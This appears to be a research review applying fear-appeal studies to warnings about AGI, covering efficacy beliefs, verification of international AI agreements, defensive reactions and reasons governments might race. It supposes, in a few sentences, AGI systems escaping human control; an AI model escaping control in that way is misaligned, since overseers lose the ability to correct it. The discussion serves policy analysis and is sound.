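Bigsby and Albarracín (2022), in *Self- and Response Efficacy Information in Fear Appeals*, looked more closely at what messages say about the remedy. They analysed 158 comparisons with 19,736 people and counted only intentions and behaviour, not attitudes. They separated claims about the remedy from claims about the audience's ability to carry it out. They also separated messages that criticised the remedy from messages that didn't mention it, which earlier meta-analyses had treated alike. Smerecnik and Ruiter, for example, told some people that condoms can prevent HIV infection and others that infection is possible even with a condom.

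| What the message said | Comparisons | Average effect |
|---|---|---|
| The remedy works | 81 | 0.35 |
| Nothing about whether it works | 60 | 0.18 |
| The remedy fails or may fail | 17 | 0.23 |
| You are able to do it | 44 | 0.29 |
| Nothing about whether you are able | 104 | 0.31 |
| It is difficult to do | 10 | 0.09 |

Saying that the remedy works roughly doubled the effect. Messages that criticised the remedy had an effect of 0.23, which is the most direct evidence against the strong hypothesis. People who heard about a danger and then heard that the recommended action might not protect them still moved slightly towards that action. Bigsby and Albarracín are cautious about this result because it rests on 17 comparisons. The frightening messages may have been more persuasive than the comparison messages in other ways. Discussing a remedy, even negatively, may also prompt people to judge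 it for themselves.

Telling people that they could carry out the recommended action made no difference. This is surprising, since Witte's and Rogers's theories both treat self-efficacy as essential. But it is not strong evidence that self-efficacy is unimportant, because only one of the 84 manuscripts that Bigsby and Albarracín included, by Wurtele and Maddux, varied self-efficacy independently of response efficacy.

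Sheeran and colleagues' 2014 meta-analysis, whose results Bigsby and Albarracín reproduce, gives a different picture. It sorted interventions by whether they changed people's beliefs rather than by their wording. Interventions that raised only the belief that the remedy works had an advantage of 0.38 over those that did not. Interventions that also raised people's confidence in their own ability had an advantage of 0.98 over those that raised neither belief. Each figure rests on only seven or eight studies, not all of which used fear appeals. Perhaps believing that they can act helps people a great deal, but a sentence telling them so seldom convinces them. If so, a reassuring last page in a briefing on AGI may have little effect on a minister who is sure that rivals would cheat.

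The remedy also looks more important within single experiments. Bigsby and Albarracín found 19 comparisons, with 2,166 people, in which the same researchers had varied what a frightening message said about the remedy. The version with the stronger remedy did better by 0.79. This is close to Peters and colleagues' 0.71 and much larger than the gap between 0.35 and 0.18 in the table, partly because some of the weaker versions criticised the remedy instead of leaving it out. Even so, the weak hypothesis may be an understatement when people doubt the remedy, because their doubts can remove most of a warning's effect.

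But leaving out the remedy doesn't always matter. Moussaoui, Claxton and Desrichard (2021), in *Fear appeals to promote better health behaviors*, tested a Red Cross online course on 230 people with unhealthy habits, mostly in Mexico. One group saw only videos about the harm these habits do, while two others also got practical advice, such as how to judge a serving of vegetables, either before or after the videos. The three groups did not differ significantly in their intention to change. However, the experiment was too small to detect a small difference, and most people probably already know that vegetables and exercise are good for them. In all three groups, people who had more confidence in the remedy and in their ability to follow it had stronger intentions to change, which again suggests that what people believe matters more than what the message contains.

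More recent vaccine research does include some apparent backfires. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns* (2024) covers 38 studies that measured intentions to get vaccinated. Fear appeals significantly raised those intentions in 18 studies and had a negligible or negative effect in four. In one case, Chinese adults who saw frightening posters for the COVID-19 vaccine were less willing to get it than those who saw posters without a fear appeal. But all these messages offered a vaccine, so a missing remedy can't explain the results, though some readers may have distrusted the vaccine. Another finding in the paper runs against Witte's model. Among people who doubted that a vaccine was effective, a message about the harm from going without it worked better than one about its benefits.

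### From health advice to limits on AGI

Together, the meta-analyses are good evidence that a warning about AGI will persuade less if it comes without a credible remedy. They do not support the claim that such a warning regularly turns its audience against the recommended action, though they do not rule out that this sometimes happens. Applying even the first claim to governments requires a long extrapolation.

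In Tannenbaum and colleagues' analysis, the participants' average age was about 23 and two-thirds were women. In Bigsby and Albarracín's, about half of the samples were made up of people aged 18 to 22. Tannenbaum and colleagues also found that fear appeals worked better in samples with more women, so the average effects may be somewhat too high for a cabinet or a general staff made up mostly of men.

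Behaviour is the outcome of most interest for AGI, but only 70 of the 248 samples measured it. A person can easily state an intention without acting on it, and so can a government that tells a summit it takes AI safety seriously. Messages had a larger average effect when they recommended doing something once, such as getting a vaccination (0.43), than when they recommended actions that people had to repeat (0.21). Signing an agreement on AGI is a single act, but complying with it means holding back for years while the technology becomes more tempting.

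About 80% of the messages in Bigsby and Albarracín's analysis concerned health. That may not be a serious problem, since Tannenbaum and colleagues found similar effects for health messages (0.28) and other messages (0.31). A more serious problem is that a person could carry out most of the remedies alone, such as getting a tetanus shot, whereas a limit on AGI also depends on what rivals do.

Environmental problems are closer to this situation, because one household's restraint makes almost no difference to them. In Bigsby and Albarracín's analysis, messages about the environment and society had an average effect of only 0.06 (11 comparisons, 2,228 people), while messages about cancer averaged 0.55. Tannenbaum and colleagues found a larger effect for environmental and social topics, 0.24 across 13 samples, with an interval from 0.02 to 0.45. But their outcomes included attitudes, and people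 may come to care more about a shared danger without doing more about it. Neither team tested whether the need for others to cooperate explains the weak effect, and these few comparisons could differ from the cancer studies in many other ways.

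## Efficacy when the remedy depends on others

When many people or states share a danger such as climate change, nuclear war or AGI, each has to think about what the others will do.

Suppose a river is about to flood a village, and a wall of sandbags would hold it back if most households filled 50 bags each. A villager may be sure that the wall would hold (response efficacy) and that he can fill 50 bags (self-efficacy), but still stay at home because he doubts his neighbours will come. He lacks collective efficacy, the belief that a group can carry out an action that averts the danger. Another villager may stay at home because she expects everyone else to come and thinks the wall will hold without her bags. People facing a shared danger therefore have to judge whether joint action would work, whether the group can manage it, and whether their own contribution matters.

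Frantz, Bushkin and O'Keefe (2024), in *Evaluating the usefulness of Protection Motivation Theory for predicting climate change mitigation*, cite three conditions that the psychologist Albert Bandura set for people to act as a group. It must be clear that the action works, that individuals can do it, and that most of them are willing and likely to do it.

Most research on shared dangers has studied households, but governments are in a different position. A household can easily conclude that its own emissions make no difference to the climate. The United States and China can't reason this way about AGI, because a limit that left out either of them would probably fail. But a state that stops developing AGI while a rival continues could lose its security, whereas a household that flies less while its neighbours don't loses only some holidays. Governments should therefore be less likely than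 households to think their efforts are futile, and more afraid of acting alone.

### Messages about climate change

In surveys, people who feel more threatened by climate change also feel more able to do something about it. Witte's model, in which people weigh threat against efficacy, might lead one to expect those who feel very threatened to feel helpless instead. Hornsey and colleagues (2015), in *Evidence for motivated control*, found the survey pattern among 4,345 Australians, even after controlling for how far people identified as "green". They then gave 212 Americans either an alarming message about climate change or one that played the threat down. Those who read the alarming message expressed more confidence in collective action.

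Hornsey and colleagues' explanation is that people dislike feeling helpless, so a threat motivates them to believe in a remedy. If so, an alarming warning about AGI could create some of the confidence in cooperation that it needs to be effective. But the experiment was small, and because it compared only two messages, it can't show whether the alarming one raised confidence or the reassuring one lowered it. People may also believe in a remedy without acting on it. In a follow-up to this work, Hanss and colleagues (2025) found that people with stronger negative emotions about climate change also took more climate action, but they measured both at one time, so the study can't show which came first. And a minister who wants to feel in control could find comfort in a national AGI programme as easily as in a treaty.

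A much larger experiment had less encouraging results. In *Addressing climate change with behavioral science*, Vlasceanu and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 59,440 people in 63 countries to one of 11 short interventions or to a control group that read a passage from *Great Expectations*. They measured participants' belief in climate change, support for climate policies and willingness to share climate information on social media. They also offered participants a dull task, searching pages for combinations of numbers. Each completed page, up to eight, paid for planting a real tree.

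A "doom and gloom" message about the consequences of climate change raised willingness to share information by about 12%, more than any other intervention, but people who saw it planted fewer trees than the control group. It also lowered support for climate policies among people whose initial belief in climate change was low to moderate.

Time probably explains part of the drop in tree planting, since the interventions that reduced it were also the longest and people have limited patience for a survey. But some negative effects remained after adjusting for time. Vlasceanu and colleagues suggest that vivid consequences may have made planting a few trees seem futile, which would fit Witte's account of people who doubt the remedy. The drop in policy support is harder to reconcile with Witte's model, because it occurred among people who doubted climate change or were unsure about it. The model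 predicts that people who see little threat will ignore the message, not become less supportive.

Two other interventions concerned joint action. One, a message about how effective collective action can be, raised support for climate policies among people with moderate to high belief in climate change. The other, an invitation to work together, slightly lowered that support among people with moderate belief. The invitation also reduced tree planting, and the message did not increase it. Perhaps people need reasons to think that a joint effort will succeed more than they need an invitation to join it.

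The kind of action a message asks for also seems to matter. *Climate Catastrophe* reports an online experiment that varied how frightening a message was and whether it gave specific advice on what to do. The advice made people more willing to take collective action, such as joining protests or signing petitions, but did not significantly increase their willingness to save energy at home. The level of fear had no overall effect on either. *Increasing Climate Efficacy is Not a Surefire Means to Promoting Climate Commitment*, by Angill-Williams and Davis, bases the conclusion in its title on a study that showed 161 people short videos about individual or collective behaviour.

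Frantz and colleagues compared personal and collective beliefs in seven online experiments with 3,761 American adults. They asked how much climate change would harm "you" and how easy and effective it would be for "you personally" to address it, then asked the same questions about "people in general". Together with political leaning and other background characteristics, the personal answers accounted for 46% of the variation in people's intentions to act on climate change, and the collective answers accounted for 40%. Using both sets of answers accounted for almost no more than using the personal answers alone.

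This seems to suggest that collective efficacy adds little. Frantz and colleagues wonder whether the reason is American individualism, and mention an Iranian study of water shortages in which collective efficacy was the better predictor. A simpler explanation may be that they asked whether people in general could act and whether it would help, but not whether people would do it, which is Bandura's third condition and the main worry about an AGI treaty. Some of the actions they listed, such as flying less, are also things people do alone.

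In these experiments, messages meant to raise efficacy raised it slightly (d = 0.21), and no type of message changed people's intentions in the combined data. None of the messages specifically targeted confidence in collective action, so the most relevant kind remains largely untested. For the same reason, the near-zero average effect of environmental fear appeals in Bigsby and Albarracín's analysis doesn't show whether such messages work.

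### Nuclear war

Nuclear war is a closer comparison with AGI, because preventing it requires restraint from rival governments. Fiske (1986), in *Adult Beliefs, Feelings, and Actions Regarding Nuclear War*, reviewed more than 50 studies, mostly surveys of Americans. People in Pittsburgh put the chance of a nuclear war in their lifetime at one in three, on average. In a national poll, about 70% of people rated their own chances of surviving one as poor. Yet most people seldom worried about nuclear war and did nothing to prevent it.

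Americans did have a preferred remedy, a mutual freeze on nuclear weapons. In one survey, 77% supported it, and this support varied little with age, sex, income or education. The typical American did not support a unilateral freeze, so people evidently wanted restraint only if the Soviet Union showed it too.

In November 1983, American television broadcast *The Day After*, a drama about the aftermath of a nuclear attack. Dozens of research teams studied its effects. People thought more about nuclear war for a few weeks, whether or not they had watched. Viewers became more pessimistic about food, medical care and their own survival, and some worried more. But study after study found no change in their views on arms control or defence spending. Some people contacted antinuclear groups, mostly to ask for information.

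Fiske notes that the film did not discuss policies or what political action could achieve, so it was something like a mass warning without a remedy. It neither won people over to disarmament nor made them want more weapons, a result closer to weak persuasion than to a backfire. The film was not a clean test, though, because most viewers already supported a freeze and a single broadcast rarely changes political opinions.

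Two small groups of Americans did act. Antinuclear activists, who wrote to Congress or gave money to campaigns, tended to believe that people could prevent a nuclear war but not survive one. Survivalists, who built shelters and stored food, tended to believe the opposite. Both took the danger seriously, but each group responded in the way it thought would work. The activists also had much more confidence in political action. Surveys like these can't show that the beliefs came first, since someone who has just built a shelter has a reason to think it will help.

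Supporters of disarmament and supporters of deterrence may both fear nuclear war, but they disagree about response efficacy. The first group thinks that having fewer weapons would prevent a war, while the second thinks that a strong arsenal would, by threatening retaliation. Someone who favours deterrence has therefore not rejected the warning or despaired of a remedy. In the preliminary surveys that Fiske cites, "disarmists" reported the most worry and anxiety, while "deterrentists" reported some. This difference may arise partly because people who already favour disarmament choose to read and think more about nuclear war.

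Other studies from the period also link action to a belief that it will work. Fiske summarises a study by Wolf and colleagues in which people were more inclined towards antinuclear activity if they thought nuclear war likely and severe, felt politically capable, and believed that political action works. These are roughly the four beliefs in Rogers's theory. *Determinants and Distinguishing Variables of Pro-Disarmament Behavior and Responsible Environmental Behavior* (Nemiroff and McKenzie-Mohr, 1992) reports on surveys of 140 adults about the arms race and another 140 about the environment. On both issues, activists differed from others in how much threat they perceived and how effective they thought their tactics were, as well as in their knowledge, sense of moral responsibility and social influences.

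*Psychological responses to the threat of nuclear war*, a thesis, describes an experiment that compared three ways of getting people to act on nuclear arms control: arousing fear, building efficacy and giving information. Men who received the fear approach were less likely to act than men who received either of the others, while women who received it were more likely to act. A government made up mostly of men might therefore respond worse to fear than the averages suggest, but one thesis is weak evidence for that.

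*Scared stiff* (1986), in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, warned activists that their "bombing run" tactics had numbed many people, and recommended appealing to more positive emotions. In *Why Doesn't Everyone Work to Prevent Nuclear War*, Fuld and Nevin (1988) argued that people did nothing because they felt their own actions didn't matter, so teaching them about the threat would achieve little unless they also gained a sense of personal efficacy.

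Much of this evidence is old, American and correlational, and newer work has not filled the gap. *People's Responses to Nuclear Weapons* (Kause, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) found 256 studies published since the end of the Cold War, but describes them as scattered and often one-off projects. Political efficacy also refers to citizens' sense of influence over their own government, whereas a minister already has that influence and has to wonder about other governments.

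### What a government would have to believe about an AI agreement

A government considering an agreement to limit AGI needs to believe five things, which only partly match the beliefs in Witte's model.

| The government must believe that | Kind of belief |
|---|---|
| The limit would reduce the danger | Response efficacy |
| Inspectors would detect cheating in time | Collective efficacy |
| The other parties would comply | Collective efficacy |
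| A party that was cheated could recover | No equivalent in the model |
| It could keep the bargain itself | Self-efficacy |

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests that an ideal agreement might restrict dangerous AI by requiring an international body to approve a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe. Because AI safety is not yet understood well enough for this, the report instead considers limits on the computing power that developers use in pre-training, the first and largest stage of training. Such a limit reduces the danger only to the extent that computing power indicates how dangerous a system is. If developers learn to build equally dangerous systems with less computing power, the parties will have to agree on a lower limit.

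The same report suggests that international cooperation may be unnecessary if the United States keeps its lead through export controls on AI chips and very strong security for its models. An American official who finds this convincing already has a remedy, so a treaty would have to look better than that remedy to win the official's support.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) sets out six layers of verification for detecting cheating and discusses some practical problems. A chip may contain a hidden backdoor. The same model may give slightly different outputs when an inspector reruns a computation, so an honest discrepancy can look like cheating. An employee who reports a violation may need protection from their own government. According to the report, earlier work left it unclear how to combine different checks without creating new weaknesses. Its list of options is progress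 towards a remedy, but a government can't rely on an option until someone has built it and shown that it works against a state determined to hide something.

Inspectors also have to detect cheating early enough for the other parties to respond. In an invented example, a cheating state needs 12 months to build a forbidden system in secret. Inspectors take five months to discover the project, and the other parties take four to agree on a response, which leaves three months. A rival that needs six months to restart its own programme will be too late, even though the inspectors found the project.

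A treaty can specify the limit and the inspectors' powers, but it can't make the necessary states join. In 2017, 122 states without nuclear weapons agreed on a treaty that prohibits developing, possessing or using them. Kause and colleagues note that 95 states have signed it, yet it does not bind the states that have the weapons. An AGI treaty that didn't bind the leading developers would have the same weakness.

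Discovering a treaty violation does not undo it. Kause and colleagues recount that the United States accused Russia of building missiles that broke the range limits in a 1987 treaty, and eventually withdrew from it. Withdrawal may be enough when a state can catch up later, but a state that has fallen months behind in AGI may be unable to. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* deliberately leaves enforcement aside, so it offers little reassurance about recovery.

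The chance of recovery affects how much a government has to trust its rivals. Suppose a government gives each outcome a score: one for mutual restraint, one for holding back while a rival cheats, and one for a race. If p is the chance that the rival complies, restraint is better than racing when

p × (mutual restraint) + (1 − p) × (being cheated) > (race)

The table uses invented scores to show how high p has to be.

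| What the government believes | Mutual restraint | Being cheated | Race | Chance of compliance needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 10 | −20 | 0 | Above 67% |
| A cheated party could recover quickly | 10 | −5 | 0 | Above 33% |
| A race would probably end in loss of control | 10 | −20 | −10 | Above 33% |
| AGI would let a cheat dominate everyone else | 10 | −40 | 0 | Above 80% |

Quick recovery makes restraint attractive even to a fairly distrustful government. The last two rows concern the warning itself. A government needs less trust to choose restraint if it becomes convinced that a race would be disastrous for everyone, including the winner, but more if it becomes convinced that AGI would make a cheat all-powerful. A briefing that makes both points could therefore make restraint either more or less attractive.

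The calculation assumes that the government would rather keep the agreement than break it. If a government values a secret lead at 15 and mutual restraint at 10, assuring it that its rivals will comply makes cheating more tempting. Such a government needs to hear that inspectors would catch it if it cheated.

A government may also doubt its own ability to comply. Its companies may resist, its military may want an exception, and the next government may withdraw. Kause and colleagues report that many states without nuclear weapons think the five nuclear powers in the Non-Proliferation Treaty have failed to take disarmament steps they agreed to in 2000 and 2010. Governments that remember such broken promises have reason to doubt one another. Domestic laws and inspections that start before a treaty could reduce a government's doubts about itself and its rivals' doubts about it, since it would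 practice controlling its own developers and others could observe it doing so.

### May a speaker offer a remedy they doubt?

If a warning works better with a credible remedy, people who warn about AGI have an incentive to make a treaty sound more workable than they think it is. Some of them doubt that rival states would ever sign one. They can seem forced to choose between honesty and effectiveness.

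Distinguishing between describing a remedy, arguing for it and overstating it solves part of the problem. A speaker can describe an agreement without being optimistic about it, by explaining what it would limit, how inspectors would check and which problems remain unsolved. A speaker can also honestly argue that governments should try it even if success is unlikely, just as a surgeon may recommend an operation that works one time in five if every alternative is worse. But the surgeon should not tell the patient that it usually works, and someone who gives a treaty a 20% chance should not tell a minister that verification is a solved problem. Leaving out the main doubts to create the same impression is also overstatement, even if every sentence is true.

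Confidence in an agreement can help it succeed when each government complies only because it expects the others to. A speaker who persuades all of them that the treaty will hold may then be proved right. This defence of optimism applies only to conditions that depend on what governments expect of one another. A speaker's confidence will not help inspectors find a hidden computing centre, for example. Even where expectations do matter, the speaker can make the honest, conditional claim that the agreement would hold if enough states expected it to.

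Overstating how well a remedy works could also do serious harm. A state that holds back because someone exaggerated the inspectors' abilities loses out if a rival cheats. If its own experts discover the exaggeration first, they may start to doubt the warning as well as the remedy. And if Hornsey and colleagues are right that frightened people want to believe in a remedy, those people will find it harder to notice when a speaker oversells one.

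Admitting doubts about a remedy makes a warning less persuasive, since warnings persuade more when they make a stronger case for the remedy. But Bigsby and Albarracín's results suggest that a warning that admits doubts can still have some effect.

A speaker who thinks a treaty is hopeless at present can also recommend smaller steps. A government could pay for research on verification, or test inspection methods in its own computing centres, without waiting for a rival to agree. The speaker should make clear that neither step would remove the danger, but a minister could believe that both are feasible.

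## Defensive responses, and whether racing is one of them

Some people who hear a frightening warning stop listening, call the danger exaggerated or attack the speaker. In Witte's model, these reactions are forms of fear control. The table describes five of them and how each might look in a government warned about AGI.

| Response | What the person does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Avoidance | Keeps away from information or thoughts about the danger | A minister stops asking for the results of safety tests |
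| Denial | Rejects the danger or plays it down | A minister who was alarmed on Monday decides by Friday that AGI is science fiction |
| Fatalism | Concludes that nothing anyone does will change the outcome | An adviser says AGI will arrive whatever governments do, so limits aren't worth discussing |
| Discrediting the speaker | Dismisses the warning by attacking the speaker's expertise, honesty or motives | An official ignores a report because its author once worked for an AI company |
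| Reactance | Resists a message that feels like pressure, to regain freedom of choice | A senator turns against a limit after campaigners say that no decent person could oppose it |

These responses are defensive only if their purpose is to relieve fear. A minister may also skip a briefing because their diary is full, or conclude from the evidence that AGI is decades away. Most questionnaires record what people think but not why, so researchers often can't use them to tell a defence from an opinion.

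### Measuring the five responses

Avoidance is the easiest defensive response to observe, because researchers can watch what people choose to find out. *When freedom of choice leads to bias* describes an experiment in which researchers falsely told people that they had an intolerance to a food additive. On a page of search results, these people chose more links with good news (for example, that the intolerance protects against diabetes) and fewer with bad news than people without the diagnosis. Other researchers ask people directly. In a survey cited in *Developing a framework for understanding health information behavior change*, 34% of college students agreed that they would rather not know how much the sun had damaged their skin.

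People can also push a thought away after hearing a warning, which psychologists call suppression. In their test of the Red Cross course, Moussaoui and colleagues asked people whether their first reaction was to want to think about the diseases. They also measured denial and reappraisal (explaining a threat away). Of the three, only suppression was associated with a weaker intention to change.

Denial is harder to measure. *Interaction between Health and Financial Status on Coping Behaviors* asked people during the COVID-19 pandemic whether they had been telling themselves "this is not real", which describes someone struggling to accept a fact. Moussaoui and colleagues asked whether the information about diseases was exaggerated, which is a matter of opinion. Answers to their three denial items were not very consistent, even after they dropped one. People with more confidence in the remedy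 also scored higher on denial, although Witte's model predicts that they would be less defensive. Perhaps people who know how to avoid a disease have some reason to think a video about it exaggerates.

Kok, Jonkers and colleagues (2010), in *Behavioural intentions in response to an influenza pandemic*, asked 1,099 Dutch adults how they would react to a flu pandemic. About 40% expected the government or the media to exaggerate the threat, and the researchers scored this answer as "maladaptive". But some of those people may have been predicting accurately, since governments and newspapers do sometimes exaggerate, and the swine flu pandemic of 2009 turned out milder than many planners had feared.

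The same survey measured fatalism with statements such as "There's nothing we can do". This is nearly the same as low response efficacy, which the survey measured by asking whether people can take protective measures. Any correlation between the two may therefore show only that researchers asked the same question twice. *Evaluating Fatalism Among Breast Cancer Survivors in a Heterogeneous Hispanic Population* uses items about life in general, such as "I feel that nothing I can do will change things". This suggests a way to distinguish fatalism from low response efficacy among government officials. An official who thinks an AGI treaty would fail because a particular rival would cheat doubts one remedy, while a fatalist would doubt every remedy.

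Psychologists call discrediting the speaker "source derogation". Fransen, Smit and Verlegh (2015) note in *Strategies and motives for resistance to persuasion* that this takes less effort than answering the arguments, because the listener has to judge only the source. In research they cite, people who received a threatening message rated its source as less objective, less expert and less trustworthy.

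Reactance is the response most closely linked to backfiring. According to the theory, people value their freedom to choose, and when a message seems to take it away they try to get it back, sometimes by doing the opposite of what they were asked to do. Fransen and colleagues list wording that tends to provoke this, such as "No other conclusion makes any sense". Researchers measure reactance with questions about anger, negative thoughts and pressure. One item in *Reactance to Social Authority in a Sugar Reduction Informational Video* is "The message tried to make a decision for me".

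The sugar video suggests that a message can provoke reactance without frightening anyone, so reactance fits awkwardly under "fear control". Reactance also doesn't always make a message fail. In *Words that trigger*, Ma, Ma and colleagues (2025) describe earlier findings on reactance and persuasion as inconsistent. *Does Reactance against Cigarette Warning Labels Matter?* asked smokers in four countries whether the warnings on cigarette packs made them angry, annoyed or irritated. Moussaoui and colleagues report that the more irritated smokers were slightly more likely to try to quit.

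### Reminders of death

A warning about human extinction also reminds people that they will die. According to terror management theory, which dates from 1986, people protect themselves from the terror of this knowledge with self-esteem and a cultural worldview, the shared values and beliefs that make life seem meaningful and promise that something of a person will outlast them.

*Death anxiety in the time of COVID-19* explains that people deal with conscious thoughts of death directly, by turning off the news or telling themselves that they aren't in a high-risk group. The theory predicts that once these thoughts leave awareness, people defend their worldview and their group, becoming warmer towards those who share their values and harsher towards those who challenge them. If this is right, an extinction warning could make officials more nationalistic and more hostile to the rivals they need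 to negotiate with. They might then race without having calculated that racing was in their interest.

In a typical experiment, people write about their own death or about something unpleasant but harmless, such as dental pain. After a distracting task, they rate the author of an essay that criticises their country. *Not so terrifying after all?* (Treger, Benau and Timko, 2023) summarises the earlier evidence. A meta-analysis of 277 experiments found a moderate average correlation of 0.35 between reminders of death and the predicted reactions. A later one found a correlation about half as large, and no robust effect on worldview defence after allowing for problems such as journals' preference for positive results.

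Treger and colleagues themselves ran five studies with Americans and failed to reproduce the effect. In the first, people who had written about their own death gave the critical author an average of 3.55 out of 7, and everyone else gave 3.56. The comparison group included 47 people who had written about all human life suddenly coming to an end, which is the nearest thing in this literature to a warning about AGI. They did not differ significantly from those who had written about dental pain or about losing all their friends and family. (An analysis that took age into account found that they judged the author more harshly than people who had written about their own death, but the result was only just significant and was one of many that the researchers tested.)

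Other researchers have also had trouble replicating these effects. *Mortality salience effects fail to replicate in traditional and novel measures* reports two experiments, with 101 Norwegians and 784 Americans, in which reminders of death did not make people more patriotic. When 21 laboratories tried to reproduce a classic 1994 result with about 2,200 participants, the average effect was 0.07, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero.

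The theory's starting point has held up better. Rife, Lambert and colleagues (2025), in *Registered Replication Report*, had about 3,400 people in 11 countries write about death or dental pain and then fill in missing letters in words. Those who had written about death were more likely to complete "COFF_ _" as "coffin" rather than "coffee", for example. But death came to mind more readily right after the writing than after a delay, and many of the theory's supporters expect the reverse. The experiment also did not test whether people with death on their minds then defend their group.

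The evidence is too weak to support a prediction that extinction warnings will make governments more nationalistic, especially as Tannenbaum and colleagues found no reliable support for the theory's predictions about messages that mention death. This doesn't prove the theory false, and Treger and colleagues mention that recruiting participants online may have weakened their results.

One experiment suggests that threats of death work differently from other threats. Hunt and Shehryar (2022), in *An empirical comparison of the Extended Parallel Process Model*, found that Witte's model predicted how people responded to the threat of arrest or serious injury. When the threat was death, a better predictor was how much people's self-image depended on the behaviour in question. If that holds for officials, those who have staked their reputations on building AGI would be the most likely to resist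 a warning about it.

### Is the extinction warning a sales pitch?

In September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had also worked at OpenAI, announced on X that he was resigning from Anthropic. He wrote that people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that this was "not a marketing stunt". Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, backed him and put the chance of human extinction within ten years at more than 10%. Anthropic was preparing to go public at the time. According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), many people took Hubinger's post as either a communications blunder or deliberate fear marketing.

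*AI might "kill us all." That's still a savvy sales pitch* (Serazio, 2026) argues that the warning can be both sincere and good for business. AI companies need enormous investment, so they have to persuade people that their product is enormously powerful, and nothing sounds more powerful than a technology that could end civilisation. Serazio, a professor of communication, thinks the warnings help the sale whether or not the speakers intend it.

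In *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, Ball objects more to the framing of the debate than to any particular probability. He argues that the AI industry has imposed the extinction story on everyone else, and that journalists wrongly assume that those who build the technology must know best. Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy*, argues that AI companies fend off regulation by flooding the debate with possible future risks, as tobacco companies did by casting doubt on evidence of harm. PopSci's *Big Tech's latest AI doomsday warning* quotes an earlier version of the charge, from an engineer who dismissed an extinction warning in 2023 as "self-serving hype" that distracted people from the harm AI was already doing.

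All these critics discredit the speakers to some extent, but that doesn't make them defensive. Fransen and colleagues distinguish people who resist a message because they are reluctant to change from those who resist because they fear being deceived. The second group wants accurate beliefs, and it is sensible to be suspicious of a speaker who stands to gain from being believed. Serazio isn't in denial either, since he accepts that the risks can be real.

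There is also evidence against the cynical reading. The Next Web's *AI researchers back an extinction warning as the Pentagon rejects it* reports that Coxon left two months before his shares in Anthropic would have vested, so leaving cost him money. The warning also complicated the company's share sale, because David Sacks, who chairs the president's council of science advisers, called for a pause until someone had investigated the claims. The AI researcher David Krueger told Canadian MPs (openparliament.ca) that concerns about extinction are decades old and predate both OpenAI and Anthropic. Smith (2026), in *AI has the worst sales pitch I've ever seen*, points out that few customers want a product that might kill them.

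This is a good answer to anyone who thinks Coxon was trying to raise Anthropic's share price. It doesn't refute Serazio, who says that a sincere warning can still help sales, and investors may like what puts customers off. It also doesn't show that Hubinger's 10% is right. A speaker's motives are a reason to check a claim more carefully, but they don't show whether it is true.

Calling a critic defensive requires evidence beyond the disagreement itself. Someone who discounts Hubinger's warning because he works for Anthropic should also discount an Anthropic spokesperson's assurance that its models have some of the industry's strongest safeguards. A critic who distrusts only the frightening statements is probably protecting a belief. It would also suggest defensiveness if a critic who had accused Coxon of chasing money learned about the shares and immediately found another reason to dismiss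 him.

Researchers could test this more directly by having the same speaker give two groups the same warning but offer only one of them a convincing remedy. If the group without a remedy trusted the speaker less, that would suggest fear was affecting its judgement. Fransen and colleagues knew of no research that had tested which motives lead to which kinds of resistance, so there is little basis for diagnosing any particular columnist's motives.

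Other critics are easy to misclassify too. Forlini (2026) complained that Coxon's post left people anxious without telling them what to do. Forlini was asking for the remedy that Witte's model says a warning needs, so the complaint isn't a defensive response. Coxon did offer a remedy the next day, telling Fox News that countries had no choice but to cooperate because an arms race would be disastrous. The Daily Wire took this as a pitch for government regulation and slower innovation. The writer may have felt pressured, which would be reactance, or may just oppose regulation.

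### Three reasons to race

Racing is not on the usual lists of defensive responses, but Kok and colleagues' flu survey shows how it could be added by mistake. They defined a maladaptive response as doing something other than what the authorities advise, and they counted agreement with "We should stock up and stay indoors" as avoidance. Elsewhere in the survey, they listed staying indoors among the protective measures that health professionals might recommend. The same behaviour was therefore classed as maladaptive or adaptive depending on whether people thought of it themselves or an official suggested it. By that standard, any government that races after hearing a call for restraint is responding maladaptively, whether or not it is racing to manage its fear.

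Suppose the president of country A hears that AGI could escape human control, is badly shaken, and within a week is telling aides that the whole idea is science fiction. The country continues its AGI programme. The president's denial is fear control, but it explains only why the warning failed to stop the programme. It gives the president no new reason to speed up, because someone who sees no danger isn't trying to get ahead of one. A president who was never alarmed would simply be unpersuaded, with no fear to control.

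Country B's leaders accept the warning. They would prefer every country to hold back, but they are sure a rival won't, and they think AGI would be less dangerous in their own hands. So they build it as fast as they can. This is an attempt at danger control with a remedy the speaker didn't recommend, like the survivalists' nuclear shelters. Krueger described something similar among the heads of AI companies. In his view, they are frightened of what they are building and want someone to defuse the race, but generally don't believe anyone can.

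A sincere attempt at danger control can still be a bad remedy. Being first might protect country B from a rival that would use AGI against it, but hurrying could make its own scientists more likely to lose control of the system.

Country C starts out like country B, but its leaders are uncomfortable building something they think might kill everyone. Over time, they persuade themselves that their engineers will keep it under control. Moussaoui and colleagues' questionnaire includes a medical version of this belief, that "the doctors will find a cure". The leaders may also think that a rival's system would escape control but theirs would not. Psychologists call this optimism bias, the tendency to believe that bad things are more likely to happen to other people. Country C therefore mixes danger control with fear control. It races to deal with the rival, and its leaders play down the remaining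 danger so that they can live with the decision.

Such a mixture is psychologically plausible, because defensive reactions don't always replace other responses. Moussaoui and colleagues cite an experiment by Blondé and Girandola in which a more frightening message made people more inclined to think they were safer than others, but also made their attitudes to the risky behaviour more negative.

Country C is difficult to recognise from what its leaders say. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, responded to Coxon's post by saying that it was easy to get caught up in a "doom loop". According to The Next Web, he thought that the free market, collaboration within the industry and engagement with government could mitigate potential harms. This may be his considered judgement or a comforting belief for a department that wants the technology. It would help to know whether his confidence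 came from evidence about safety or followed from a decision to go ahead.

### Telling them apart

What a government does is better evidence of its reasons than its speeches.

| What to look at | Country A: denial | Country B: calculation | Country C: a mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence about safety | Leaders avoid it | Leaders seek it out, including bad news | Leaders welcome reassuring results and neglect the rest |
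| Safety work | They fund little | They fund it, because they need a system they can control | They fund it, but go ahead when it falls short |
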